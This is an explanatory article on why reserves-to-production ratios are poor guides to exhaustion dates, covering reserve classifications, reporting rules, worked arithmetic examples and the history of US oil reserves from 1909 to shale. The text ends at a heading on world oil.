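# Reserves-to-production ratios and why forecast exhaustion dates keep moving

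## What reserves, resources and the reserves-to-production ratio measure

The reserves-to-production ratio (R/P) is the reserves of a raw material divided by one year's production. Reserves are the part of the material that geologists have identified and that producers can extract profitably with present technology and prices. The result is a number of years, so a claim that there are "50 years of oil left" almost always means that reserves at the end of some year were 50 times that year's production.

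The Energy Institute's *Methodology* (2025), which explains the terms in a widely used annual compilation of energy statistics, defines the reserves-to-production (R/P) ratio as the time remaining reserves would last if production continued at the previous year's rate. Statista's *Proved oil reserves to production ratio worldwide from 1980 to 2020* (2021) keeps that condition but interprets a world ratio of 53.5 as about 54 years "before being depleted". That interpretation also requires that nothing be added to reserves in the meantime, but people have been adding to them all along. Stoppel (2026) writes in *Wie viele Jahre reicht das Erdöl noch?* ("How many years will the oil last?") that experts were already warning of the end of oil in the 1980s, and that the world now consumes more of it than ever.

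Kazakhstan's proved oil reserves would last about 55 years at the current production rate, according to Energy Ministry figures in Xinhua's *Kazakhstan's oil reserves sufficient for 55 years* (2026). The ministry also reported that the country had added 404.7 million tonnes to its reserves over five years. Only 66.4 million tonnes, about a sixth, came from newly registered fields. The rest came from further exploration and reassessment of fields already registered. Reserves can grow in known fields because the term "reserves" doesn't cover all the oil in them.

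### Reserves and resources

Reserves are part of resources, which are all of a material thought to exist in a form that someone could extract now or later, including what is undiscovered or too costly today. Geologists usually show how the two relate in a grid called the McKelvey diagram. One axis shows how certain geologists are that the material exists, and the other shows whether extracting it would be profitable. The Bureau of Land Management's *Classification of Mineral Reserves and Resources* traces the scheme to a 1972 article by Vincent McKelvey, then director of the U.S. Geological Survey. The standard version is in the U.S. Bureau of Mines and U.S. Geological Survey's *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980), better known as Circular 831.

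| | Identified, demonstrated | Identified, inferred | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic** | Reserves | Inferred reserves | Undiscovered resources |
| **Marginally economic** | Marginal reserves | Inferred marginal reserves | Undiscovered resources |
| **Subeconomic** | Subeconomic resources | Inferred subeconomic resources | Undiscovered resources |

"Demonstrated" means that geologists have sampled the deposit closely enough to measure it, or at least to assume that it continues between the sampling points. "Inferred" material lies beyond those points and may not have been sampled at all. Undiscovered resources are deposits that geologists postulate, either in districts that already produce the mineral or in places where nobody has yet found any. The grid excludes material too poor to be worth considering even in the future, and everything that producers have already extracted.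 In the circular, "reserves" on its own means the top left box.

So the R/P ratio uses one box out of the whole grid, and the boundaries of that box move.

Exploration moves material into categories of greater geological certainty. A new discovery turns undiscovered resources into identified ones, and drilling around the edges of an old deposit turns inferred material into demonstrated material. Much of what companies add to reserves comes from drilling around old deposits.

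A rise in price can turn resources into reserves by making a deposit profitable to extract, and a fall can reverse this. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *119 publicly traded global oil and natural gas companies added proved reserves* (2022) lists oil and gas prices, spending on exploration and development, and sales and acquisitions among the factors that affect companies' reserves. Sales and acquisitions can increase one company's reserves without any change in the ground.

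Technology can both make extraction cheaper and get more oil out of the same rock. The recovery factor is the share of the oil in a reservoir that producers can bring to the surface. It started very low for American tight oil, which is held in rock so dense that it has to be fractured before the oil flows. S&P Global reported in 2016 that recovery had risen from around 5 percent to above 10 percent in some of the best areas. An increase from 5 to 10 percent doubles the amount of oil that can be recovered from the same reservoir.

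If a government closes a region to mining, the ore there may still be well measured and profitable, and the circular has compilers record it separately as restricted reserves. Whether a later reader includes it in a total depends on the definition they choose. The circular describes the classification as "necessarily arbitrary" because its criteria do not always match natural boundaries. The physical part of the classification (how much rock, of what grade, at what depth) is fairly stable, but compilers have to redo the economic part whenever conditions change.

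World copper reserves, for example, were about 280 million tons in 1970, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (2026). Mines have since produced about 712 million tons, yet reserves in 2024 stood at 980 million. Additions over the period must therefore have come to about 1,410 million tons, twice what the mines produced. The 1970 estimate of *resources*, including undiscovered copper, was 1.6 billion tons. Production since then plus current reserves slightly exceeds that, so the resource estimate was not a firm limit either.

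The Survey describes reserves as a "working inventory". A company pays to drill and measure ore because it expects to mine it, and has little reason to do this for ore it won't mine for sixty years. On this view, the 280 million tons of copper reserves in 1970 mostly reflected how much copper the industry had by then found worth measuring and could mine at a profit.

### Proved, probable and possible

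Reserves figures are estimates. Engineers cannot inspect an oil reservoir directly, so they infer its volume and behavior from a limited number of wells. The oil industry therefore reports reserves at several levels of confidence. Its main common standard, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), or PRMS, requires reserves to be discovered, recoverable, commercial and still in the ground. Discovered oil that producers cannot yet develop commercially counts as "contingent resources", and undiscovered oil counts as "prospective resources".

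For oil that passes the tests, engineers using probabilities give three cumulative figures:

- **Proved reserves (1P)** have at least a 90 percent chance of being equaled or exceeded by what producers actually recover.
- **Proved plus probable (2P)** have at least a 50 percent chance. This is the best estimate.
- **Proved plus probable plus possible (3P)** have at least a 10 percent chance.

A hypothetical field has 100 million barrels of proved reserves, 60 million of probable and 80 million of possible, and produces 8 million barrels a year. Its R/P ratio is 12.5 years on proved reserves, 20 years on the best estimate, which adds probable reserves, and 30 years on the high estimate, which also adds possible reserves. All three ratios are correct, but published ratios normally use only proved reserves.

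This has a consequence that is easy to miss. If engineers set the proved figure where they have a 90 percent chance of beating it, then they should usually beat it, and upward revisions over a field's life are what an honest estimate would lead one to expect. Adding fields together strengthens the effect. Suppose ten fields each have a best estimate of 100 million barrels and a proved figure of 80 million, with bell-shaped uncertainties that are independent of one another. The ten proved figures add up to 800 million. But bad luck in one field tends to offset good luck in another, and the amount that the ten fields *together* have a 90 percent chance of reaching is about 937 million. So a total of proved reserves can be much more cautious than its parts. (This depends on the independence. If the engineers all share the same mistaken method, or the same mistaken price, the errors add up instead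 of cancelling.)

Companies that sell shares in the United States follow the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009) defines proved reserves as quantities that geological and engineering data show, with "reasonable certainty", to be economically producible from known reservoirs under existing economic conditions, operating methods and government regulations. The wording is close to that of PRMS. However, PRMS evaluators use a consistent forecast of future costs and prices, while companies reporting to the SEC normally have to use recent prices.

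Until the 2009 revision, "recent" meant the price on a single day at the end of the year. The revised rule uses the average of the twelve first-of-the-month prices. If oil cost $80 a barrel on the first day of every month but fell to $50 on December 31, a company whose only field is profitable only above $60 would have no proved reserves that year under the old rule. Under the revised rule, it would report the whole field.

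The same revision also changed what companies could count as reserves. The SEC had excluded the extraction of bitumen, the tar-like oil in oil sands, from its definition of oil and gas production, and had limited the technologies that companies could cite as evidence of reserves. It relaxed both restrictions. It also let companies disclose probable and possible reserves, which now have their own rows in the reporting table in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An investor comparing a company's reserves before and after such a change would have to work out how much of any increase came from drilling and how much from the new rules.

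PRMS also requires a real intention to produce, which Circular 831 does not. Under the circular, ore can be a reserve before anyone has built a mine, as long as extraction would be profitable. Under PRMS, reserves belong to a project, and the owner should generally expect to start it within five years. If the project stalls, or costs rise so much that it may not go ahead, the evaluator has to move the oil back to contingent resources. A geologist using the circular could therefore count a deposit as reserves when an engineer using PRMS would not, even if they agree about what is in the ground.

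National totals are even looser. The Energy Institute warns that its country figures do not necessarily meet the definitions that companies follow under SEC rules, and it did not update the oil reserves tables in its *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Mineral figures have similar weaknesses. For some countries, the U.S. Geological Survey repeats an old number for years because it has no new information. For others, it subtracts production since the last estimate, which lowers the ratio even if more has been found. For Australia, it uses a category that includes some resources as well as reserves. A footnote on copper from the U.S. Geological Survey (2026) gives 27 million tons as the Australian amount that meets the stricter industry code. For Russia, it is sometimes unclear whether a figure refers to ore or to the mineral inside it.

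### A worked example: one ore body, three grades

The cut-off grade is the lowest quality of ore worth processing. A modest reduction in it can multiply reserves.

A hypothetical copper deposit that geologists have mapped completely holds 10 million tonnes of rich rock at 2 percent copper, 40 million tonnes of middling rock at 1 percent, and 150 million tonnes of poor rock at 0.5 percent. These contain 200,000, 400,000 and 750,000 tonnes of copper respectively. The poor rock contains more copper than the other two combined because there is so much more of it. The mine produces 20,000 tonnes of copper a year.

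If mining and processing a tonne of rock costs $45 and copper sells for $3,000 a tonne, each tonne of rock must contain 15 kilograms of copper to cover its cost, which makes the cut-off grade 1.5 percent. (This ignores losses in processing and the cost of opening the pit.) Only rock at or above that grade counts as reserves. If the copper price then doubles to $6,000, the cut-off falls to 7.5 kilograms. If a new process later halves the cost of mining and processing, the cut-off halves again.

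| | Cut-off grade | Rock counted (million tonnes) | Copper in reserves (tonnes) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5% | 10 | 200,000 | 10 |
| After the price doubles | 0.75% | 50 | 600,000 | 30 |
| After the cost halves | 0.375% | 200 | 1,350,000 | 67.5 |

Reserves have grown almost sevenfold. Nobody discovered anything, and the amount of copper in the ground is exactly what it was. (For simplicity the table leaves out what the mine extracted in between.)

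The increase is real for the mine's owner, because the poor rock was not worth mining at the start and now is. But the added copper is in lower-grade rock. The mine had to process 50 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal at the start, and averaged over the final reserves it has to process 148. If the price returned to $3,000 while the new process stayed in use, the cut-off would go back to 0.75 percent and more than half the reserves would no longer count as reserves.

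In this example, lowering the cut-off further once it is below 0.5 percent adds nothing, because the deposit has no poorer rock. Whether a real material behaves like the early rows of the table or like the end of it depends on its geology, which the R/P ratio doesn't measure.

### What growth in use does to the number of years

So far production has stayed constant. Suppose instead that it grows at a steady rate *g* each year, and that nobody adds to reserves. Total production over the next *t* years is then P × (e^(gt) − 1)/g, where P is production now. Reserves run out when this total equals R. Solving for *t* gives

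t = ln(1 + g × R/P) / g

If the ratio is 50 years and production grows 2 percent a year, g × R/P is 1, so the reserves last ln(2)/0.02, or about 35 years. That is 15 years less than they would last at constant production.

| Yearly change in production | Time to exhaustion at R/P = 50 | Time to exhaustion at R/P = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 69 years | never |
| 0 | 50 years | 100 years |
| +1% | 41 years | 69 years |
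| +2% | 35 years | 55 years |
| +3% | 31 years | 46 years |

Growth in production shortens the time to exhaustion more when the R/P ratio is large. At 2 percent growth, doubling reserves from 50 to 100 years' worth of current production delays exhaustion by only 20 years. This is the best argument that R/P ratios are too optimistic. The reasoning is sound, but it drops only the assumption of constant production and still assumes that reserves are fixed. If reserves also keep growing, the formula is no better as a forecast than the plain ratio.

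The way oil fields produce is another reason not to read either number as an exhaustion date. A field's output usually rises to a peak and then declines over many years as pressure falls, rather than holding steady until the oil runs out. Users would therefore feel a shortage well before reserves reached zero, and some oil would still be flowing long after the supposed exhaustion date.

### What a steady ratio requires

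Reserves change from year to year by simple bookkeeping:

next year's reserves = this year's reserves − production + additions

Here "additions" means everything that enters reserves, minus whatever leaves for reasons other than production. Discoveries, higher prices, better technology and looser rules can all add to reserves.

Suppose the ratio stays at some value T. Reserves are then always T times production, so if production grows at rate *g*, reserves have to grow at *g* too. That growth amounts to T × g times a year's production. Additions must supply it, and must also replace what producers extracted, so in total they come to

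additions = (1 + T × g) × production

To hold T at 50 while production grows 1 percent a year, additions must be 1.5 times production every year (1.495 if growth is counted in whole years). At 2 percent growth, they must be twice production. An industry holding its ratio at 10 needs additions of only 1.1 times production at 1 percent growth. A high ratio that stays flat on a chart while production grows therefore reflects large additions to reserves.

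The ratio can also stay constant with no additions, but only if *g* equals −1/T. At a ratio of 50, this means production falls by 2 percent a year. An industry that has stopped finding or upgrading anything can therefore wind down slowly while its R/P ratio stays at 50 years.

Here are three invented countries, each starting with production of 100 units a year and reserves of 5,000, and each followed for 30 years.

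| | Additions over 30 years | Production over 30 years | Production in year 30 | Reserves in year 30 | R/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production grows 1% a year | 5,250 | 3,500 | 135 | 6,750 | 50 |
| Production is flat | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Production falls 2% a year | 0 | 2,260 | 55 | 2,740 | 50 |

These countries look the same in the last column, so a steady ratio is compatible with both abundance and decline. The columns for production and additions can distinguish the two, or at least narrow the possibilities. The source of the additions also matters, because 3,000 units from new discoveries and 3,000 units from a revised definition look identical in the total.

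Kazakhstan's figures allow a rough check of this kind. If the ministry calculated its ratio of 55 years from the 4.26 billion tonnes it reports as recoverable reserves in fields under development, production was about 77 million tonnes a year. Additions of 404.7 million tonnes over five years average about 81 million a year. On those figures the country was roughly replacing what it extracted, so the ratio could stay at 55 years for some time and exhaustion would get no nearer.

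Much lower ratios can also persist. According to Visualizing Energy's *Is the reserve-to-production ratio for fossil fuels a meaningful indicator?*, the ratio for oil in the United States fell to about ten years in the 1960s and has stayed fairly close to that since. Without additions to reserves, keeping the ratio at ten would have required American production to fall by a tenth every year.

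## United States oil: a century of replaced reserves

In 1874, when the American oil industry was fifteen years old, the chief geologist of Pennsylvania predicted that kerosene lamps would use up the country's petroleum by 1878. *Are We Running Out of Oil?* (Porter 1995) lists many later forecasts of the same kind. Porter wrote it for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, which had an interest in showing that oil was not running out. But most of the forecasts came from government geologists, and anyone can now check their published numbers.

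Writing for the U.S. Geological Survey in 1909, Day estimated that the country would produce between 10 and 24.5 billion barrels of oil in its whole history and run out by about 1935. In 1916 a geologist at the Bureau of Mines told the Senate that production would peak within five years and that the country faced "a national crisis of the first magnitude". David White, the Survey's chief geologist, wrote in 1919 that the peak would come "possibly within three years". Production did not peak until 1970, and by the end of 1993 producers had extracted more than 164 billion barrels.

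Porter offers a charitable reading of Day's estimate, which looks absurd now. The opening of the 1909 report limited the estimate to fields that companies had already developed, mainly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, and the figures were reasonable for those fields. Later passages referred to the whole country without repeating the limit. In Porter's reading, Day made a fair estimate of something like reserves, which readers mistook for an estimate of all the oil the country would ever produce.

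### The official record

In 1922 the US Geological Survey and the American Association of Petroleum Geologists estimated the country's remaining oil at about 9 billion barrels. They classed 5 billion of it as "oil in sight" and the other 4 billion as "prospective and possible". In 1925 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published an estimate of proved reserves alone. It excluded undiscovered fields and oil that known fields would probably yield later but that nobody had yet proved. API published new estimates in 1934 and 1936 and then every year until 1979, when the Department of Energy took over.

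| End of year | Proved reserves (billion barrels) | Production that year (billion barrels) | R/P (years) | Produced since the previous row (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 (oil "in sight") | 5 | about 0.45 | about 11 | |
| 1946 | 20.9 | 1.73 | 12.1 | 27 |
| 1958 | 30.5 | 2.37 | 12.9 | 27 |
| 1970 | 39.0 | about 3.5 | about 11 | about 35 |
| 2008 | 19.1 | 1.67 | 11.4 | about 100 |
| 2014 | 36.4 | 2.87 | 12.7 | 13 |
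| 2021 | 41.2 | 3.83 | 10.7 | 25 |

The 1946 and 1958 figures are API's, from Zapp's *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States* (1962). Reserves for 1970 come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Natural Gas Liquids Proved Reserves*. The 2008 and 2014 rows come from the same agency's *Total U.S. proved reserves of crude oil and lease condensate*, and the last row comes from its *Crude Oil Proved Reserves, Reserves Changes, and Production* (2022). The last three rows exclude lease condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas at the well.

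The United States had 21 billion barrels of proved reserves at the end of 1946. Producers extracted about 200 billion barrels over the next 75 years, yet proved reserves at the end of 2021 were twice as large as in 1946. They did not cover more than 13 years of production on any of these dates.

Visualizing Energy describes a longer decline, from a ratio of more than 40 years early in the twentieth century to about ten in the 1960s. The high figure can only apply to the first years of the century. Day's lower estimate equals about 43 years of production at the rate of the time. By the end of 1914, a new estimate of all the remaining oil, proved or not, equaled only about 20 years of production, as did the 1922 estimate. The 5 billion barrels "in sight" would have lasted 11 years. API's estimate for 1936 was 13 billion barrels, or about 12 years at the average production rate of 1922 to 1945.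 So most of the fall from 40 had happened before anyone published a formal figure for proved reserves, and some of it may come from comparing early estimates that included unproved oil with later ones that did not.

Since then the ratio has hardly moved. John Kemp, a columnist at the news agency Reuters, says it has stayed between 9 and 12 years since at least the late 1940s. API's figures go slightly higher, to 13.6 years in 1949.

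The series also combines estimates from two sources, API and the government, which both published figures for three years in the late 1970s. Porter calls the differences very slight, but for the end of 1978 API reported 27.8 billion barrels and the government 31.4 billion, 13 percent more. Anyone who joins the two series without accounting for this gap will mistake the change of source for a rise in reserves.

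### Reserves as a working inventory

The best-known explanation for why the ratio has stayed so low for so long came from Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Nobody finds a reserve, just as nobody finds a factory," he wrote, in a line that Kemp quotes. An oil company, like a copper miner, pays to prove a deposit only if it expects to sell the contents soon enough to make a profit.

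Interest is a large part of the reason companies prove only the oil they expect to sell soon enough. At 10 percent annual interest, a dollar spent now on proving a barrel must return $2.59 if the company sells the barrel in ten years, and $17.45 if it sells the barrel in thirty. A company does better to prove only enough oil to plan its wells and pipelines, and to prove more as it uses that up.

Visualizing Energy gives a similar explanation for the early fall in the ratio. Massive discoveries in Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and California set off surges of investment, and producers built more capacity than they could sustain. As the market matured, they stopped investing in assets that would not earn money for decades, and the ratio settled at roughly 10 to 15 years.

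If Adelman was right, reserves should follow drilling, and to a fair extent they have. During the Second World War producers raised output but could not get enough steel for new wells. Additions to reserves slowed, and after the war people worried that the fighting had "drained America". Drilling then increased, according to Zapp, from about 25,000 wells a year near the end of the war to more than 57,000 in 1956. From 1947 to 1958 companies produced 26.6 billion barrels and added 36.2 billion to reserves.

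On this account, dividing reserves by production to find out when oil will run out is a plain mistake. In 1950, a former chairman of API's reserves committee was already complaining that the calculation had "almost developed into a habit" among those who worried about future supply. Porter compares proved reserves to the groceries on a shop's shelves, which don't show how much food there will be in future.

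The comparison of reserves to a shop's stock is fair but incomplete. A shop whose suppliers go out of business one after another can still keep ten days' stock on its shelves by selling less. Adelman acknowledged this, writing that companies renew reserves "if—and only if—there is enough inducement to invest in creating them". His account explains why the ratio is low and steady, but not whether enough new oil is available at a price that people will pay.

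### Kern River

Adelman's example was the Kern River oil field in California. Drillers discovered it in 1899, and by 1903 it was the most productive field in the country, producing 17 million barrels a year. John Carter, a Standard Oil official, visited in 1905. According to the chronology *Kern County*, he told his managers that "death and destruction surround that field" and that it had a year or two left at most.

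In 1942 the estimate of the field's remaining oil was 54 million barrels. By 1986 operators had produced another 736 million barrels, and the estimate of what remained had risen to 970 million. Together these come to about 1.7 billion barrels, more than thirty times the 1942 estimate.

Steam made most of the difference at Kern River. The field's oil is heavy and thick, and much of it would not flow to a well by itself. Output declined slowly for sixty years until operators introduced steamflooding in the 1960s (Tennyson 2005, *Growth History of Oil Reserves in Major California Oil Fields*). Operators pump steam into the reservoir to thin the oil so that it flows to the wells. *Kern River Field* (Swartz, Knauer and colleagues) reports that output rose from 19,000 barrels a day in the late 1960s to more than 142,000 by the mid-1980s.

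At that rate, the 970 million barrels of 1986 would have lasted about 19 years, until 2005. Coburn's 1993 paper *Kern River Field* cited experts, already familiar with steam injection, who estimated that operators would eventually recover 2 billion of the roughly 4 billion barrels originally in the ground. Operators produced the two-billionth barrel in 2007, when the field was still yielding more than 80,000 barrels a day.

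The 1942 figure of 54 million barrels wasn't careless, since steamflooding was still two decades away. It would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of all the oil in the ground.

Kern River is also an exceptional field, which is why people quote it. Tennyson compared all 52 of California's giant fields, those expected to yield more than 100 million barrels in total. Only 12 kept growing strongly when they were old. The other three-quarters had largely stopped growing 20 to 30 years after discovery. Three of the six offshore giants shrank within about ten years of starting production, presumably because they produced less than engineers had projected. The late growers were mostly very large fields with thick oil or other features that suited them to steam or water injection.

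### Where the added oil comes from

Most oil added to reserves comes from fields that companies already know. Of the 36.2 billion barrels that American companies added from 1947 to 1958, new fields and new pools supplied 6 billion, or about a sixth. The rest came from extensions and revisions of known fields. Specialists call this reserve growth, although what grows is the estimate of a field's total recoverable oil, including oil already extracted, so a field's remaining reserves can fall while that estimate rises.

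*The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth* (Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs, 2009) sorts the causes of reserve growth into geological, technological and definitional ones. It was part of the UK Energy Research Centre's review of the evidence on oil depletion.

Geological growth means there is more oil in the field than people thought. Companies drill at the edges and find that the field extends further, or drill deeper and hit another reservoir. Better knowledge can also raise the estimate for rock already drilled. The giant East Texas field is Zapp's example. By the end of 1935 it had 19,519 producing wells and little room for more, and the estimate of its total recoverable oil was between 2 and 3 billion barrels. By the end of 1957 it had already produced more than 3 billion, and the estimate exceeded 5 billion. The size of a field can take a long time to become clear. In 1948 the trade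 press recognized 12 giants among the fields found in the previous ten years. In 1958 it recognized 32 from the same ten years.

Technological growth comes from a higher recovery factor. In 1966 engineers expected to recover 29.5 percent of the oil in known fields in the Lower 48 states (all except Alaska and Hawaii). By 1979 they expected to recover 32.1 percent from the same fields, which already held most of the country's reserves. That increase meant 9 percent more oil from those fields. Porter attributes more than 56 percent of reserve additions in the Lower 48 during those years to this change. Nobody has been able to extend the calculation, because the data series ended in 1979.

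In California, the effect was larger and lasted longer. Tennyson reports in *Recent and Potential Growth of Known Recoverable Oil in California, U.S.A* that the state's known recoverable oil rose from 23.8 billion barrels in 1980 to 30.7 billion in 2004. More than 4 billion barrels of the increase came from heating heavy oil.

A higher price can make more oil recoverable by paying for steam or extra wells, but price also affects which known oil counts as reserves. The average American oil price fell from $17.23 a barrel in 1997 to $10.88 in 1998, and reserves fell 7 percent, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *US crude reserves plunged 7% in 1998*. Reserves fell partly because some oil was no longer profitable to produce and partly because companies decided not to drill some wells.

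The remaining explanation is caution. First figures for proved reserves are meant to be low, so later ones tend to rise even if engineers learn nothing surprising. Thompson and colleagues quote a 1997 book by the geologist Lawrence Drew, who claimed that oil companies keep three sets of books: an optimistic one for selling deals, a conservative one for the bank and one in between for the engineers. In his experience, even the optimistic figures turned out too low, and he wrote that "they all grow with the passage of time."

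### Projecting a field's size from its age

If estimates of field size tend to grow, an analyst who takes today's estimates at face value will predict too little oil. One earlier forecast of American discoveries was far too low because it was based on the estimated sizes of known fields at the time, which doubled in less than ten years.

A growth function is meant to correct for this. An analyst collects the estimates that engineers made for many fields at different ages and works out how much larger, on average, the estimate is at each age than it was at discovery. Call that multiple G. An estimate for a field of age *a* then gives a projection for a later age *b*:

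projected total at age *b* = current estimate × G(*b*) / G(*a*)

Thompson and colleagues cite a 1996 government study of offshore fields in the Gulf of Mexico. Estimates of a field's size had typically doubled by the time it was six years old, and by age 40 they were four times the original figure. If the doubling took exactly six years and the quadrupling exactly 40, G is 1 at discovery, 2 at six years and 4 at 40 years. Here are three hypothetical fields, each with a current estimate of 100 million barrels.

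| Age of field | Current estimate (million barrels) | Multiplier to age 40 | Projected total at age 40 (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 6 years | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 40 years | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All three | 300 | | 700 |

Suppose producers have already taken 30 million barrels from the six-year-old field and now extract 7 million a year. Its reserves are 70 million barrels, which gives an R/P ratio of 10 years. If the projection is right, 170 million barrels remain, or about 24 years at the same rate.

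Growth functions describe averages, and individual fields vary widely around them. A study of 934 fields in the Gulf of Mexico found that about half grew between 1975 and 2002, a fifth shrank and the rest barely changed. The averages also depend on who calculates them. A later study put growth at eightfold over 50 years, and when an analyst applied eight published functions to the same 1996 data on American fields, the forecasts differed widely.

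The usual functions use only a field's age, as a stand-in for the drilling and investment it has received. Growth can also speed up when prices are high and slow down when they are low. Past growth may be a poor guide to newly discovered fields. One study of gas reserves in the Gulf found that growth dropped after 1987, when three-dimensional seismic surveys let engineers measure a field more accurately at the outset. A better first estimate leaves less room for later growth. New fields also tend to be smaller, and small fields have generally grown less.

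### The dispute over backdating

In 1999 the oil analyst Jean Laherrère published an article whose title asked whether reserve growth was technological progress or "bad reporting and bad arithmetic". He leaned toward the second answer, arguing that the growth in American data came mainly from companies' overly cautious initial reports. Companies book a revision in the year they make it, long after the field was discovered. A related argument is that if analysts credit each revision to the year of discovery instead, the growth disappears from recent years.

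In a hypothetical case, explorers find a field in 1950 and report 100 million barrels, and by 1990 engineers have raised the estimate to 400 million. An ordinary reserves table records 100 million barrels of additions in 1950 and the other 300 million over the next forty years, while a backdated table records all 400 million in 1950. The totals are the same, but the ordinary table suggests that the industry keeps finding oil, while the backdated one suggests that it is relying on an old discovery.

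During the Second World War, American officials credited all the revisions and extensions that companies had made by 1945 to the years of discovery. This raised the figure for reserves at the end of 1936 from about 13 billion barrels in the ordinary series to about 22.5 billion.

Backdating is useful for estimating how much oil explorers found in a given year, and it corrects the assumption that rising reserves mean discoveries are going well. It is less useful for showing what producers could count on at the time. Zapp points out that many of the wells needed to extract the larger quantity did not exist in 1936. Companies also could not have planned around oil they would not learn about until 1945.

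Backdated tables are also biased against the latest discoveries, which always look small because old fields have had decades of revisions and new ones only a few years' worth. Zapp called this the "lag element" and warned that it made recent trends look worse than they were. The recognition of 20 more giants among the fields discovered from 1939 to 1948 is an example.

Backdating hides reserve growth within any one edition of a database, but comparing the same fields across editions reveals it. Thompson and colleagues made this comparison with a commercial database covering the world. The estimated total for fields discovered before 2000 rose by 11 percent between the 2000 and 2007 editions.

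Thompson and colleagues had a second reason to doubt that cautious reporting was the main cause of reserve growth. Outside the United States, many databases use best estimates (proved plus probable reserves), which should fall about as often as they rise. Yet the best estimates for large fields in British waters rose by about 50 percent on average over 27 years, and no large field's estimate fell. For 186 giant fields outside the United States, the estimates rose by 26 percent between 1981 and 1996, more than growth functions based on cautious American data would have predicted. Thompson and colleagues concluded that reserve growth is "real, significant and not primarily the result of conservative reporting".

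The evidence shows that growth occurs even where first estimates are supposed to be neutral, so cautious rules cannot be the whole explanation. It doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, as the authors acknowledge. Some of the apparent growth may come from the databases themselves. One study found 465 billion barrels of growth worldwide between 1995 and 2003, but attributed only 175 billion to growth in the classic sense and the rest to new and revised data. The largest increases were in the Middle East, where the figures are least reliable. The critics' argument is stronger for American proved reserves, for which the rules are strict, but even there East Texas and Kern River produced far more oil than the early estimates.

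### 1970 to 2008: decline at a steady ratio

Optimists about oil supply have mostly been right so far, but Zapp's optimistic forecast of 1962 fared badly. He concluded that a lack of undiscovered oil would not limit American production capacity for at least 10 to 20 years, and probably for much longer, provided that drilling kept expanding as it had since the war. He estimated that the country would eventually produce a total of 590 billion barrels. The geologist M. King Hubbert had estimated in 1956 that the Lower 48 would produce only 150 to 200 billion barrels, with a peak in the late 1960s or early 1970s. Many in the industry and in government ridiculed him. Production peaked in 1970, and by the mid-1970s the Geological Survey had cut its own estimates of the country's total oil roughly in half.

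Hubbert was only partly right. He predicted that production would fall as steeply as it had risen, but it didn't, and Porter found that by 1993 Hubbert's curve was nearly 30 percent below actual production in the Lower 48. But Hubbert was right that output would soon stop growing, which the people who trusted reserve growth had gotten wrong. This was the most important question for anyone planning American energy supply in the 1960s.

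Between 1970 and 2008, US oil production fell by half, from about 3.5 to 1.67 billion barrels a year. Reserves also fell by half, so the R/P ratio was about 11 years at both dates and did not reflect the decline.

Companies were still replacing most of the oil they produced. Had they added nothing, production would have had to fall by about 9 percent a year to keep the ratio at 11, but it fell by about 2 percent. According to the table, producers extracted about 100 billion barrels while reserves dropped by 20 billion, so additions must have come to roughly 80 billion. Replacing four of every five barrels was enough to disprove any forecast that 1970 reserves would be gone by 1981, but the industry still went through a long, slow contraction.

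The period is also a hard test for Adelman's account. Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s, which should have given companies a strong incentive to invest. Reserves still fell from 29.8 billion barrels in 1980 to 28.4 billion in 1985, though more slowly than in the 1970s. Defenders can argue that the test wasn't clean, because federal price controls kept American producers from earning the full world price for much of the 1970s, and production rose slightly once the government lifted them. Porter also blames restrictions on drilling in promising areas and competition from cheaper oil abroad. These factors surely mattered, but cheaper oil abroad means that American oil had become relatively expensive to find and extract, which is roughly how a company experiences depletion.

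Ending the period in 2008 slightly strengthens the pessimists' case, because oil prices collapsed late that year while the SEC's old rule still based reserves on year-end prices. Revisions removed about 2 billion barrels in 2008 and restored nearly 1.9 billion in 2009. At the end of 2007, reserves were 21.3 billion barrels and the ratio was 12.6 years, so the decline since 1970 is large whichever end year is used.

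### What shale changed

American oil production grew to two and a half times its 2008 level by 2019, when it reached 4.17 billion barrels. Reserves rose from 19.1 to 44.2 billion barrels over the same period, passing their 1970 record in 2017. An analyst looking at the data available in 2008 could reasonably have expected production to keep shrinking.

Most of the new oil came from shale and other tight rock. Geologists had long known about many of these formations, but companies couldn't extract the oil at a profit until drilling and fracturing methods improved, helped by several years of high prices. By the end of 2012, tight oil made up 22 percent of the country's proved reserves (McAleavey 2014, *January 2013 crude oil reserves were the highest since 1976*).

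Little of this was discovery in the ordinary sense. From 2009 to 2014, companies added 21.4 billion barrels by extending known fields and only 1.2 billion by finding new ones, according to *Total U.S. proved reserves of crude oil and lease condensate*.

Some of the early increase may have come from the SEC's looser reporting rules, which took effect around the same time. But most of the increase must be real, because producers extracted 37.5 billion barrels from 2009 to 2021, almost twice the reserves of 2008.

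Reserves were also sensitive to price. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reported that in 2019 companies added more through extensions and discoveries than they produced, but lower prices forced them to revise older estimates downward, and reserves (with lease condensate) ended the year almost unchanged. AJOT's *Proved reserves of US crude oil and lease condensate declined by 19%* attributes the fall in 2020 largely to lower prices in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. For crude oil alone, downward revisions that year exceeded upward ones by 8.8 billion barrels, more than twice what producers extracted. In 2021 reserves rose by 5.3 billion barrels.

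The ratio changed little during the boom, from 11.4 years in 2008, before it began, to 10.6 in 2019, near its height. Companies proved and produced more oil, just as they had proved and produced less over the previous four decades. In 2023, reserves including lease condensate fell by 3.9 percent while production rose by 7.8 percent, which lowered the ratio by about a tenth. It has dipped by that much several times since 1946, with growth following some dips and decline following others.

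## World oil: the steady ratio and the changing definitions behind it

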